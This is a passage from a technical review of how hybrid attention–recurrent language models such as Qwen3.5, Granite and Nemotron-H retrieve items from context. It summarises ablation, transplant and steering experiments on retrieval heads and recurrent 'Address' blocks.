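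MMLU improves by only three points. The model scores 39.2% with no attention, compared with 46.0% for the original. This suggests that recurrent heads can learn to fetch the answer letter reasonably well when the whole model is trained together. The much larger MMLU gap in the stacked Llamba may be partly due to the lack of joint training.

The choice of heads matters more than their number. A hybrid that kept all 96 heads in layers 1, 6 and 11 reached 82% on the five retrieval-heavy tests, while one that kept all 96 in layers 4, 9 and 14 reached 95.5%. The top 20 heads are spread over 11 of the 16 layers, so a design that keeps or replaces whole layers cannot select only those heads. The paper does not include a test of ten randomly chosen heads, which would be the most direct control.

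### How much recurrent memory does the lookup still need?

In the same paper, the researchers tested how far the recurrent state could shrink once attention handled retrieval. They kept 20 attention heads and reduced each recurrent head's state from 64 by 64 numbers to 64 by 8, then to 64 by 4.

| State per recurrent head | Dictionary (%) | SWDE (%) | MMLU (%) | Knowledge tests (% of original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
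| 64 × 64 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 101.9 |
| 64 × 8 | 90.0 | 71.0 | 41.0 | 102.1 |
| 64 × 4 | 72.6 | 69.0 | 37.0 | 101.0 |

Bick and colleagues describe the loss from the first reduction as limited. They claim that such a hybrid needs five to six times less memory than comparable ones. However, their memory calculation combines the smaller state with 10 attention heads, while the accuracy figures for that state come from a model with 20 heads.

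Accuracy on the dictionary task fell by 27 points with the smallest recurrent state, even though all 20 attention heads were still in place. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the drop, because the knowledge scores hardly changed. This hybrid therefore made some use of its recurrent memory for retrieval, which is evidence against the exclusivity claim.

Switching off single heads in the finished hybrid gave a similar result. The researchers counted a head as crucial if dictionary accuracy fell below 70% without it. Eleven of the 20 attention heads were crucial, but only 5 of the 492 recurrent heads were. This concentration in attention is to be expected, because the researchers had selected heads for exactly this task.

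Removing one recurrent head in layer 9 cut accuracy to 1.6%, about as much as removing any of the four most important attention heads. The experiment doesn't show what this recurrent head does. It could gather entries for the three attention heads in layer 10, or it could do something unrelated but corrupt those heads' input when removed.

### Heads that identify the task

Some heads convey which task a prompt's examples illustrate, such as naming a country's capital when the examples are "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo". Researchers call such a head's average output for a task a function vector.

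Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that perform the lookup in two hybrids. The parallel Hymba-1.5B has 25 attention heads and one Mamba head in each of its 32 layers. The sequential Zamba2-1.2B has 192 attention heads across 6 layers and 2,368 Mamba-2 heads across 37 layers. They gave the models prompts with scrambled examples, replaced one head's output with its function vector for the task, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. They took the heads that raised it most as candidates.

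They then tested the top-scoring 2% to 20% of heads by mean ablation and by steering (adding the function vectors on prompts without examples). As a control, they did the same to random heads outside the top 20%.

In both hybrids, steering the attention heads clearly improved answers on tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming capitals, while steering the Mamba heads helped only slightly. This was true in Zamba2 even though it has twelve times as many Mamba-2 heads as attention heads.

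The results for Hymba were less clear-cut. Its Mamba heads did contribute, since steering both kinds of head worked better than steering attention heads alone. But ablating random control heads did more damage than ablating the top-scoring Mamba heads. One likely reason is that some heads outside the top group matter for other purposes. For instance, averaging out the Mamba head in the first layer caused a larger drop in performance on these tasks than averaging out any other head. The first layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B is similarly fragile.

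On tasks that require understanding a passage, such as detecting hate speech, the function vectors explained much less. The top heads were less concentrated, and steering the Mamba heads lowered the scores of both hybrids. The top heads for the two kinds of task overlapped by at most 31% in Hymba and 23% in Zamba2.

The specificity claim therefore needs a qualification. Some attention heads help determine what the model does with a question, rather than returning an item from the prompt. Counting this as retrieval because the heads infer the task from earlier examples would stretch the claim to cover almost anything that attention does over a distance.

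### Is the attention layer the right unit?

In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should choose between attention and recurrence for each head separately. In Qwen3-1.7B, they found that a few heads in a layer contributed strongly to the right answer on a long retrieval test, while many others in the same layer contributed almost nothing. Layer outputs changed only gradually from one layer to the next, so comparing layers gives little guidance on where to put attention.

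They ranked heads by transplant instead of setting them to zero. Take two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in the number to be retrieved, and let $m$ be the logit of the right number for $x$ minus that of the other number. The importance of head $h$ is

$$I_h=\frac{m(x)-m(x;\,o_h\leftarrow o_h')}{m(x)-m(x')}$$

where $o_h\leftarrow o_h'$ means that the head's output comes from the run on $x'$. A score of 0 means that the swap changes nothing, and a score of 1 means that this head alone shifts the answer as far as changing the whole prompt would. To prevent compensation, the researchers clamped later attention outputs to their normal values.

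A search for earlier heads that feed the important ones stopped finding new heads after about two rounds, which suggests a short chain of heads, like gathering and aggregating. A hybrid that kept full attention in one eighth of its heads matched the long-context performance of one that kept it in a quarter of its layers.

Disabling individual heads also tests the specificity claim better than disabling whole layers. Switching off every attention layer removes the retrieval heads along with many others, so the damage to ordinary text prediction in Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 may not come from the heads that do the lookup. Bick and colleagues disabled only heads chosen for retrieval in Zamba2-7B, and the knowledge scores fell by just four points even with 60 heads off. So an attention layer can do several jobs while some of its heads are quite specialised.

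A list of retrieval heads is valid only for the test that produced it. Bick and colleagues found that a single space at the end of the dictionary prompt changed the result. Individual heads had a noticeable effect with 20 to 30 entries when there was no space, but the dictionaries had to be much longer to produce a similar effect when there was one, perhaps because the model then spreads the lookup over more heads. A list that contains only attention heads can also miss part of the lookup, such as the part performed by the recurrent head in layer 9 of the distilled Llama.

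## How do recurrent layers prepare the lookup?

An attention head computes its query and keys from the residual stream, which includes the outputs of the recurrent layers below it. Those layers could therefore affect the lookup by changing the query, the keys or both. In 2026, one group found recurrent layers that determine the query, and another found that recurrent layers supply part of the key.

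### Where does retrieval first appear?

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen studied the query by giving four hybrids a dictionary of eight word pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asking "What is the value of mango?" They also supplied the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the correct next word was "wood". Two of the hybrids were Qwen3.5 models, which use Gated DeltaNet layers. The other two, Granite-4.0-H models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, use Mamba-2 layers. All four answered at least 99% of these prompts correctly.

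Most of the detailed results are for Qwen3.5-9B. It has 32 layers, numbered from 0, and every fourth one is an attention layer, so its recurrent layers come in blocks of three.

To find where the lookup happens, the researchers removed the upper layers of the model and took the answer directly from the layers that remained. Accuracy was no better than guessing among the eight values until they kept attention layer 19. Adding that layer raised retrieval from 0 to 67% of the full model's performance, on a scale that counts guessing as zero. Scores on knowledge tests, by contrast, rose gradually as they kept more layers. Layer 19 is therefore the first reading layer, the attention layer at which the model looks up the item.

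*Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* describes a similar jump in models with 340 million parameters. The signal that a probe could detect at the last token changed abruptly at one layer, but among the hybrids this happened only in those that could do the recall task. An abrupt change shows where a lookup takes effect, but not what the earlier layers contribute, because they are all still running.

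### Removing a block and transplanting its output

Zeng and colleagues therefore tested each recurrent block in two ways. In the removal test, they zeroed the output of the block's token mixers at every token and left the MLPs and attention layers on. In the transplant test, they copied the block's output at the last token from one prompt into another with the same dictionary but a different question, and checked whether the model then answered the first prompt's question.

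| Recurrent block in Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removal | Attention to the right entry in layer 19 after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.83 | not applicable |
| Layers 0–2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Layers 16–18 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

Without layers 16–18, layer 19 hardly attends to the right entry, although removing them has little effect on accuracy. Their output at a single token determines which entry the model retrieves. In two other prompt formats, transplanting that output redirected 97% and 98% of the answers, while transplanting the output of any other block redirected none. The researchers call layers 16–18 the Address block and layers 0–2 the Encode block.

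### Why does the model survive the removal?

Zeng and colleagues attribute the intact accuracy to two later attention layers, 23 and 27. The recurrent blocks after the Address block carry a weaker signal of which entry the question is about, and this is enough for the later layers to find that entry. The model does become less certain, as the right value's lead over an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6 logits.

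An example with invented numbers shows how removal and transplant can give such different results. Suppose the Address block adds 10 to the score of the entry named in the question, and the other blocks together add 3.

| Condition | Score for mango | Score for cherry | Entry retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run, question about mango | 13 | 0 | mango |
| Address block removed | 3 | 0 | mango |
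| Address output from a prompt about cherry | 3 | 10 | cherry |

Removing the main signal leaves the weaker one, which still points to the right entry. A transplant replaces the main signal with a strong but wrong one that the weaker signal cannot outweigh.

Transformers also compensate in this way. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer made another layer compensate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating mechanism is already active before the ablation. They studied four transformers that judged whether statements were true, and varied the signal from one or two important neurons in steps, from its normal value to its value for the opposite verdict. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 changed their effect on the verdict roughly in proportion to the signal.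 In 52 of these, the change countered the change in the signal, so weakening the signal also weakened their opposition to the verdict, which looked like repair.

On Zeng and colleagues' scale, removing the signal is the halfway point and replacing it with the opposite signal is the endpoint. A transplant is therefore a larger intervention than removal, as well as a more specific one. They tested only complete removal and complete replacement of the Address block, so their results don't show how the later attention layers respond to intermediate strengths.

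A successful transplant does not show that the model needs the Address block. Qwen3.5-9B answers most of these prompts correctly without it, but removing it from the smaller models cut accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in the 1-billion-parameter Granite.

### What does the Address block supply?

To separate the Address block's effect on the query from its effect on the keys, the researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B with and without the block. They then recomputed the attention in layer 19 using the query from one run and the keys from the other. When both came from the intact run, the right entry received about 230 times the typical weight of the other entries. With the query from the run without the block, this ratio fell to about 4, and the right entry ranked first in only about half the prompts. With the keys from that run instead, the ratio was still about 120 and the right entry always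 ranked first. The Address block therefore mainly affects the query.

They also tried copying the Address block's outputs at the dictionary's tokens, which did not redirect any answers. This control provides little evidence about the keys, because the outputs at those tokens are the same in both runs. Both prompts contain the same dictionary, and the model processes it before the question.

The researchers next tested the recurrent state. They ran both prompts up to the second-last token, copied the states of layers 16–18 from one run into the other, and let the model process the last token. This redirected 99% of the answers. Copying the states of layers 0–2, the states of layers 12–14, or the Address block's input at the last token redirected none. By the second-last token, the Address block's state already contained the information about which entry to look up.

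The recurrent state did not have to hold the name for long, because the supplied answer begins "The value of mango is", which puts the name only a few tokens before the point where the model must answer. The test shows that a recurrent state can direct a lookup, but not that it can carry the name from a question thousands of tokens back. Leaving the name out of the supplied answer and placing more text after the question would test whether it can.

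### Can one model use another model's block?

If the Address block's role is general, a block from one hybrid might work in another. Zeng and colleagues tested this between Qwen3.5 and Granite, which were trained separately by different companies and use different recurrent layers. The models represent information differently, so the researchers fitted linear maps between the two sets of activations and left both models' weights unchanged.

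The first experiments transplanted only the block's output. A transplant from Qwen3.5-0.8B into the 1-billion-parameter Granite redirected 98% of the answers, and one in the opposite direction redirected 91%. The next experiments replaced the whole block, so the donor's layers had to process the receiving model's text. The table gives the receiving model's accuracy.

| Donor → receiver | Block removed | Linear projection instead | Donor block, mixers off | Donor block |
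|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite 1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite 7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

In the first three rows, the replacement works only when the donor's recurrent mixers are on. The linear maps and the donor's MLPs are therefore not enough, and the recurrent computation must supply something that both models can use. Two blocks can supply this even if they work differently inside.

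The experiment in the last row was less successful. The 7-billion-parameter Granite has two reading layers, each preceded by its own Address block. The researchers had to run those two blocks in Qwen without the attention layer that normally separates them. They also cut Qwen off after layer 19 to prevent later layers from compensating, which limits its normal accuracy to 0.75.

### What changes in larger models?

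The researchers repeated removal and transplant in six Qwen3.5 models. The accuracies below are averages over the three prompt formats, so the figure for the 9-billion-parameter model is 0.92 here rather than 1.00.

| Model | Accuracy with Address blocks removed | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
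| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In the four smaller models, one Address block directs three reading layers, because the first reading layer influences the later ones. In the two largest, different blocks direct different reading layers, so the researchers had to transplant several blocks at once to redirect the answer. Someone who transplanted one block at a time in Qwen3.5-27B could wrongly conclude that its recurrent layers have no control over retrieval.

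Model size alone doesn't determine whether retrieval survives the removal. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, depends heavily on its Address blocks, while the 27-billion-parameter model does not.

### What does the Encode block supply?

Removing layers 0–2 of Qwen3.5-9B destroys retrieval, but Zeng and colleagues found that a much simpler linear projection can replace the block for this task. The projection processes each token separately, so it cannot mix tokens.

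| Layers 0–2 | Retrieval accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.00 | 10.6 |
| Linear projection for each token | 1.00 | 44.7 |
| Mixers off, MLPs on | 0.00 | 1,059 |
| Removed, including MLPs | 0.00 | about 60,000 |

For retrieval, the block only has to pass on each token's identity in a form that later layers can use. Removing it therefore destroys retrieval because later layers receive input they can't use, not because they lose information that only the block's mixing could supply. The mixing does matter for ordinary text, since perplexity rises about fourfold with the projection.

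The researchers compare the Encode block to the gather heads that Bick and colleagues found. The resemblance is loose, because a gather head combines several tokens and the linear projection cannot. Some later layer must still connect "mango" with "wood" when the projection is used.

### How does a stored key point to the right value?

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, studied how models make that connection. In their example, a text contains "Anna Oslo" and later repeats "Anna", and the model should continue with "Oslo". The table adds a second pair, "Ben Rome", and compares two ways of forming the keys.

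| Stored token | Value | Key made from the token itself | Key made from the token before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Anna | Anna | none |
| Oslo | Oslo | Oslo | Anna |
| Ben | Ben | Ben | Oslo |
| Rome | Rome | Rome | Ben |

A query for Anna matches the first row and returns "Anna" if each key describes its own token, but matches the second row and returns "Oslo" if each key describes the token before it. Real keys can contain both kinds of information, but the lookup works only if Oslo's key contains enough about Anna. In the hybrids that Cheng and colleagues examined, the layers before an attention layer carry the name to Oslo's position. The attention layer then matches the query with that key and copies the value.

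They tested this account in three steps:

1. Run the prompt normally and measure how far the logit of the right value exceeds that of a distractor, such as "Rome".
2. Change what a recurrent layer adds at Oslo's position. Use its output from a prompt in which a different name comes before Oslo, scaled to the same size. The margin between the two logits falls.
3. Leave this change in place but restore Oslo's original key inside the attention layer. Measure how much of the margin returns.

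| Model | Margin lost | Margin regained from the key | Margin regained from the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small controlled hybrid, two layers | 4.42 | 4.42 | 0.12 |
| Pretrained recurrent hybrid, 79M | 2.71 | 2.68 | at most 0.06 |
| Pretrained recurrent hybrid, 318M | 2.22 | 1.84 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 1.42 | 0.03 |

Restoring the key recovers nearly all the loss in three of the models. The figure for the 318-million-parameter model is the sum of the gains from two attention layers, which suggests that the model spreads the lookup over both. Restoring the value hardly helps, so the name matters for finding Oslo, not for copying it. In the first two models, restoring the key at a different position made the margin worse.

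Restoring the query had almost no effect, but this largely follows from the design. In most of these tests, the altered layer is directly below the attention layer, and the change is at Oslo's position, so it has not yet reached the token that forms the query. The control therefore doesn't rule out that recurrent layers help build the query.

In Qwen3.5-4B, losing 1.44 logits cuts the odds of the right value over the distractor to about a quarter. This is a clear contribution from one layer at one position, but the right value may still be ahead after the loss.

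### How does the name reach the value's position?

The recurrent layers' short convolutions are an obvious way to prepare the lookup. In Gated DeltaNet, separate convolutions act on the layer's own queries, keys and values. Cheng and colleagues removed earlier tokens from these convolutions around Oslo's position in their two pretrained recurrent hybrids.

Removing the earlier tokens from the recurrent layers' queries almost eliminated the preference for the right answer. The margin fell by 2.69 from 2.54 in the smaller model and by 2.04 from 2.22 in the larger one. Removing them from the values changed the margin by 0.34 at most. The recurrent layer's query at Oslo may contain Anna, which would let the layer read the entry for Anna from the state and add it to Oslo's vector. This short lookup, one token back, would prepare for the attention layer's longer one.

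In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found that small Mamba models without attention also depend on their convolutions. These models failed at associative recall when the convolution covered only the current token, but could learn the task when it also covered the previous token. Most of them finished the lookup in a single layer. After corrupting the key in the prompt, the researchers could recover Mamba's answer by restoring the activation at the query. In an attention model, they had to restore the activation at the value's position, where that model had stored the connection between key and value.

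The token just before a value is not always enough to identify it. In "Anna chose Oslo" and "Ben chose Rome", that token is "chose" both times, so the model needs the name before it. Cheng and colleagues trained small models with a single local layer to write the keys. Accuracy was 100% when the name was within that layer's reach and about 50% when it was not.

Several local layers can extend this reach, as Samba's attention windows do. If each of $L$ sliding-window layers covers $W$ tokens, including the current one, together they reach $L(W-1)$ tokens back. Three layers with a window of two therefore reach three tokens back. In a pretrained hybrid with this layout, changing the word three tokens before the value affected what these layers added at the value's position, but changing the word four tokens before did not.

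Recurrent layers have no such fixed limit, but they may use the same short steps. Restricting the convolutions in the pretrained recurrent hybrids to the current token and the one before it hardly reduced the models' ability to tell such records apart. Cheng and colleagues take this as support for a relay through successive layers. However, they shortened only the convolutions, so the recurrent state may also have carried the name.

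### When the recurrent state does the recall itself

A recurrent layer does not have to leave the final lookup to attention. Cheng and colleagues showed this in small hybrids with one memory layer followed by one attention layer. Leaving out the final projection, the MLP and a scaling factor that depends only on $g$, each head of the memory layer computes

$$S_t=\gamma S_{t-1}+\beta_t v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=v_t+g\gamma S_{t-1}q_t$$

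This is Mamba-2's update with a fixed decay $\gamma$ and a gate $\beta_t$ on writing, and $g$ sets how strongly the state affects the output. An entry ten tokens old keeps about 0.1% of its strength with $\gamma=0.5$ and about 90% with $\gamma=0.99$.

The researchers trained models with different settings and changed the recurrent layer's output at either the stored value or the query. The last two columns show the effect of each change on the logit margin.

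| $\gamma$ | $g$ | Recall accuracy | Effect at the stored value | Effect at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 93.0% | 7.07 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 3.5 | 97.7% | 0.00 | 24.67 |

When the recurrent layer has a weak state, it prepares the stored key and attention does the lookup, whereas a recurrent layer with a strong state supplies the recalled value directly at the query. The two models have similar accuracy, so a recall benchmark could not distinguish them.

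At an intermediate setting ($\gamma=0.95$, $g=2$), only three of five training runs developed the attention route, and average accuracy was 79.7%. Part of the difficulty was that the model used the same convolution to prepare keys and to run its own memory. With separate parameters for these two jobs, all five runs succeeded and accuracy rose to 96.3%.

In the strong-state model, the exclusivity claim is false even on the narrow reading, because the recurrent layer returns the item itself. But this model is tiny and has a simple additive memory, so it shows what a hybrid can learn rather than what large hybrids usually do. Afendulev and colleagues tested nine released hybrids with an attention cache and a recurrent state taken from different contexts, and the retrieved value followed the cache.

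### Do the two accounts fit together?

The two accounts describe different sides of the same comparison, between a query and a key. To find "wood", both the query and the key stored with "wood" must contain "mango". The recurrent layers can add "mango" to both.

Two findings about the keys in layer 19 appear to conflict. Layer 19 is the first reading layer in both Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have the same layout. Zeng and colleagues found that removing layers 16–18 from the 9B model hardly affected the keys in layer 19, but Cheng and colleagues found that altering layer 18 in the 4B model damaged a key there. The models and prompts differ, but the difference in methods may also help explain the conflict. Removing layers leaves in place whatever earlier layers have already put into the key, while using the output from another prompt adds a wrong name. Removal could therefore hide the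 role of these layers in the keys, just as it hid their role in the answer.

Zeng and colleagues' closest test does not settle this. They exchanged two names in the dictionary and restored each block's original outputs at the names, but in Cheng and colleagues' account the important information is at the values. A transplant at the value positions, between dictionaries with different names, would test both accounts in the same model.

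The exclusivity claim, read broadly, is false for the models in these experiments. In Qwen3.5-9B, for example, inserting recurrent output from a prompt about another item changed almost every answer. Kale and colleagues also found recurrent layers that carry a key to the reading layer when the model has to work out the key itself. The experiments on Qwen3.5 and Granite in this section are consistent with the narrow reading, because attention still performed the lookup.

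The local-mixing claim is better supported, although local mixing turns out to be part of retrieval rather than a separate job. Carrying "Anna" to "Oslo" takes one step, and carrying "mango" to the end of the supplied answer takes only a few. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from longer texts in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. In hybrids with about 200 million parameters, they limited either the recurrent layers or the full-attention layers to a reach of roughly 2,048 tokens. Perplexity on long documents rose sharply when they restricted attention but barely changed when they restricted recurrence.

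Qiao and colleagues conclude that these recurrent layers store little long-range information, which is compatible with the layers preparing nearby queries and keys. However, 2,048 tokens is far more than a few neighbouring words. They also trained probes to identify a hidden needle and found that accuracy rose mainly at attention layers. Such a probe could miss what an Address block contributes, because the block supplies the name of the item to look up, not the item itself.

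The prompts in the two main studies make a clear result more likely. Zeng and colleagues used eight pairs of single-token words and repeated the name exactly, to build matched prompts and isolate retrieval. A natural question may paraphrase the name or match several facts. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports that nearly half the predictions of RecurrentGemma-2B and the 1-billion-parameter Granite fitted none of the three retrieval mechanisms under study. Transplanting the Address block redirected at least 92% of that Granite model's answers in the dictionary tests, but the mechanism this reveals may be only part of how the model retrieves from other text.

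## Does retrieval in a hybrid happen only in attention layers?

In at least four hybrids, retrieval also happens in recurrent layers. Kale and colleagues found that attention layers do most of the lookup, but recurrent layers after the last attention layer can also find an item in their own memory and make the model more likely to choose it. This effect is usually too small to change the answer, so a test that scores only answers would miss it.

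### A question that takes two lookups

Suppose a prompt says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asks where the ball is. The question doesn't mention Alice, so the model has to find her name first, then use it to look up the garden. The dictionary questions for Qwen3.5 and Granite were easier in this respect because they contained the name to look up.

Each prompt contains 17 facts in one of three forms. In the arrow task, the facts link codes, for example NOG to CFG and CFG to 39, and the model has to follow the links from NOG until it reaches a number. The binding task uses friends and apartment numbers, and the word task uses objects, owners and places. Most experiments used 200 generated sets of facts.

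The main test is the transplant introduced earlier, which copies the last token's vector from a donor prompt into a recipient prompt. In the donor, Alice is in the office (line 14), while in the recipient she is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen (line 14) and Carol is in the hall. The ball in the recipient belongs to someone whose location the prompt doesn't give, so carrying over only the word "ball" would not lead the model to a location.

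Besides the key effect $\kappa$, which is the garden's change in logit minus the hall's, the researchers measure a position effect $\pi$ and an answer effect $\alpha$ in the same way:

$$\pi=\Delta\ell(\text{kitchen})-\Delta\ell(\text{hall}),\quad \alpha=\Delta\ell(\text{office})-\Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

The position effect is large if the vector contains the line number, and the answer effect is large if the vector contains the donor's finished answer. The table gives an example with invented numbers for one transplant just before the reading layer and one just after it.

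| Place | What would favour it | Logit change, transplant before | Logit change, transplant after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | the name Alice | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| Kitchen | line 14 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Hall | nothing | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Office | the donor's answer | +0.3 | +4.4 |

Before the reading layer, the key effect $\kappa$ is 1.1, $\pi$ is 0.3 and $\alpha$ is −0.2. A key effect of 1.1 multiplies the odds of the garden over the hall by $e^{1.1}$, or about 3. The vector still holds Alice's name at this point, and the recipient's layers look up that name in the recipient's facts. After the reading layer, $\kappa$ is −0.2, $\pi$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is 4.0. By then the donor run has already looked up Alice in its own facts, so the vector contains "office".

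### Where does the name turn into an answer?

Kale and colleagues repeated the transplant at the input of every layer in twelve models: five sequential hybrids, two parallel hybrids and five transformers. They took the reading layer to be the one across which $\alpha$ rises most. All the models did both the arrow and binding tasks except RecurrentGemma-9B, which did only the arrow task because it was not accurate enough on the binding task.

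In all 23 of these runs, the key effect was largest at the input of the reading layer. This was not guaranteed, because the answer effect typically builds up over about seven layers. If the reading layer were a random attention layer from that stretch, the key effect would be largest at its input in about three of the nine model families tested, rather than in all nine.

The researchers also calculated how much of the rise in $\alpha$ happens across attention layers. If $\Delta_l$ is the change in $\alpha$ across layer $l$, attention's share is

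$$\frac{\sum_{l\,\in\,\text{attention}}\max(\Delta_l,0)}{\sum_{\text{all }l}\max(\Delta_l,0)}$$

For example, if $\alpha$ rises by 3.8 across the attention layers and by 0.2 across the recurrent layers, attention's share is 95%. The table gives the results for the sequential hybrids on the arrow task, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Attention layers | Reading layer | Key effect at its input | Attention's share |
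|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 4 | 40 | 1.13 | 95% |
| Nemotron-H-4B | 4 | 40 | 0.66 | 94% |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 4 | 35 | 1.07 | 96% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 12 | 29 | 0.83 | 96% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 6 | 33 | 1.06 | 88% |

In Nemotron-H-8B, 95% of the conversion happens in attention layers, although these make up only four of its 28 token mixers. The transplant did not rule out a larger role for recurrence, because the recipient's recurrent layers still held their own memory of the recipient's facts and could have used the transplanted name to search that memory.

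Attention's share of the rise also depends on the task. In Nemotron-H-8B, it fell to 86% on the word task, where recurrent layers after the last attention layer contributed 9% of the rise. When the researchers replaced the places in that task with room numbers, attention's share went back up to 94%.

Other tests support the interpretation that the vector carries a name. When the experimenters moved Alice to a different place in the recipient, the favoured answer changed to her new place. They also replaced the donor with others that shared only one feature with it. In Nemotron-H-8B, donors that shared the name made the name's place 3.4 times as likely relative to the recipient's other candidates. Donors that shared only the answer or only the line number made that place less likely.

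The vector also carries a weaker pointer to the line, with a position effect of 0.36 in Nemotron-H-8B. In the transformer Qwen2.5-7B, the two effects were nearly equal, at 0.86 and 0.87.

In every model, the key effect is smaller after the reading layer than before it. In the two Nemotron-H models and Granite it disappears, because their reading layer is also their last attention layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, where many attention layers follow, it falls by only about a quarter on the arrow task. The vector still contains the name just after the reading layer, where a probe choosing among three names found the right one 62% to 86% of the time.

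### How does the name reach the reading layer?

To test whether recurrent layers carry the name to the reading layer, the researchers used two donor prompts with the same answer on the same line, one leading to Alice and the other to Bob. During the Alice run, they replaced the last-token outputs of selected recurrent layers with those from the Bob run. They let the run continue to the reading layer and transplanted the resulting vector into the recipient. If the selected layers carry the name, the recipient should look up Bob instead of Alice.

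They compared the recurrent layers that raised the key effect most with as many nearby recurrent layers that hardly changed it. The table gives each lookup's strength as a percentage of its strength after a transplant from an unaltered Alice or Bob run.

| Model (layers swapped) | Chosen layers: Alice remaining | Chosen layers: Bob gained | Comparison layers: Alice remaining | Comparison layers: Bob gained |
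|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B (3) | 10% | 31% | 72% | 26% |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro (3) | 8% | 17% | 99% | 2% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B (1) | 70% | 39% | 98% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B (4) | 30% | 51% | 100% | 2% |

In three of the models, the swap removed most of the lookup for Alice. Swapping in outputs from a donor with the same name but a different answer left the lookup intact, so the loss isn't just damage from the swap. The lookup for Bob was only partial, so the reading layer must also depend on something from elsewhere. Granite relies mainly on one recurrent layer for the name, but in Nemotron-H-8B the comparison layers supplied almost as much of Bob's name as the chosen ones, so that model probably spreads the name over many recurrent layers.

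These results agree with the finding in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that recurrent layers build the query for the attention layer, and extend it to a name that the question doesn't contain. They don't show that recurrent layers computed the name. In all five sequential hybrids, the accuracy of a probe for the name rose most at an attention layer. An earlier attention layer may therefore have identified Alice as the ball's owner, and recurrent layers may then have carried her name forward.

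At the reading layer, a few attention heads do most of the lookup. Kale and colleagues chose eight of the 32 heads on separate prompts and inserted only those heads' changed outputs into an otherwise normal run. This reproduced nearly all of the key effect in Nemotron-H-8B, 93% to 96% of it in Nemotron-3-Nano, and 69% to 75% in Granite. The chosen heads reproduced more of the effect than any random set of eight tested. The effect mostly vanished when the heads kept their outputs from the donor prompt, so they must search the recipient's facts rather than pass on a result from the donor's.

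In Nemotron-3-Nano, recurrent layers also supply the name a second time. The key effect falls at attention layer 33, builds up again mainly at recurrent layer 37, and falls again at attention layer 42. To isolate the second supply, the researchers removed the name before layer 33. Some of the lookup at layer 42 survived. Replacing the output of layer 37 then removed 64% of what remained, while replacing the output of recurrent layer 39 removed none.

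### Can recurrent layers finish the lookup?

The hybrids that Kale and colleagues tested on this question have two to eight recurrent layers after the last attention layer. Anything those layers retrieve from the prompt must come from their own memory. On the word task, a transplant just after Nemotron-H-8B's last attention layer still shifted the recipient by 0.42 logits towards the place stored for the transplanted name. The shift disappeared when the researchers held the outputs of the five remaining Mamba-2 layers at their normal values.

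They then tested the memory directly by rewriting it:

1. The model reads a test prompt in which the ball belongs to Alice. Alice is in the garden, Bob in the kitchen and Carol in the hall. The question is where the ball is.
2. Just before the last token, the experimenter replaces the recurrent states of all layers after the last attention layer. The new states come from a control prompt with the same facts, which asks about Carol's cup.
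3. The experimenter repeats the run with states from a prompt that also asks about the cup but exchanges two places, so that Alice is in the kitchen and Bob is in the garden.
4. The result is the difference between the two runs.

The question about the ball, the KV cache and the vector entering these layers are the same in both runs. If the layers look up Alice in their memory, the kitchen should gain on the other two places. If they merely copy the answer to the question about the cup, the hall should do equally well in both runs, because the answer to that question never changes. Here $\Delta\ell$ is a place's logit with the exchanged memory minus its logit with the control memory, and the two measures are

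$$\sigma_{\text{test}}=\Delta\ell(\text{kitchen})-\Delta\ell(\text{garden}),\qquad \sigma_{\text{own}}=\Delta\ell(\text{kitchen})-\Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

The exponential of each measure gives the factor by which the odds change. The table also shows how often the kitchen gained on both other places.

| Model | Recurrent layers after last attention | Odds, kitchen over garden | Odds, kitchen over hall | Kitchen gained on both |
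|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | × 2.7 | × 2.0 | 100% |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | × 1.7 | × 1.5 | 99% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | × 1.5 | × 1.4 | 99% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 4 | × 1.3 | × 1.2 | 91% |
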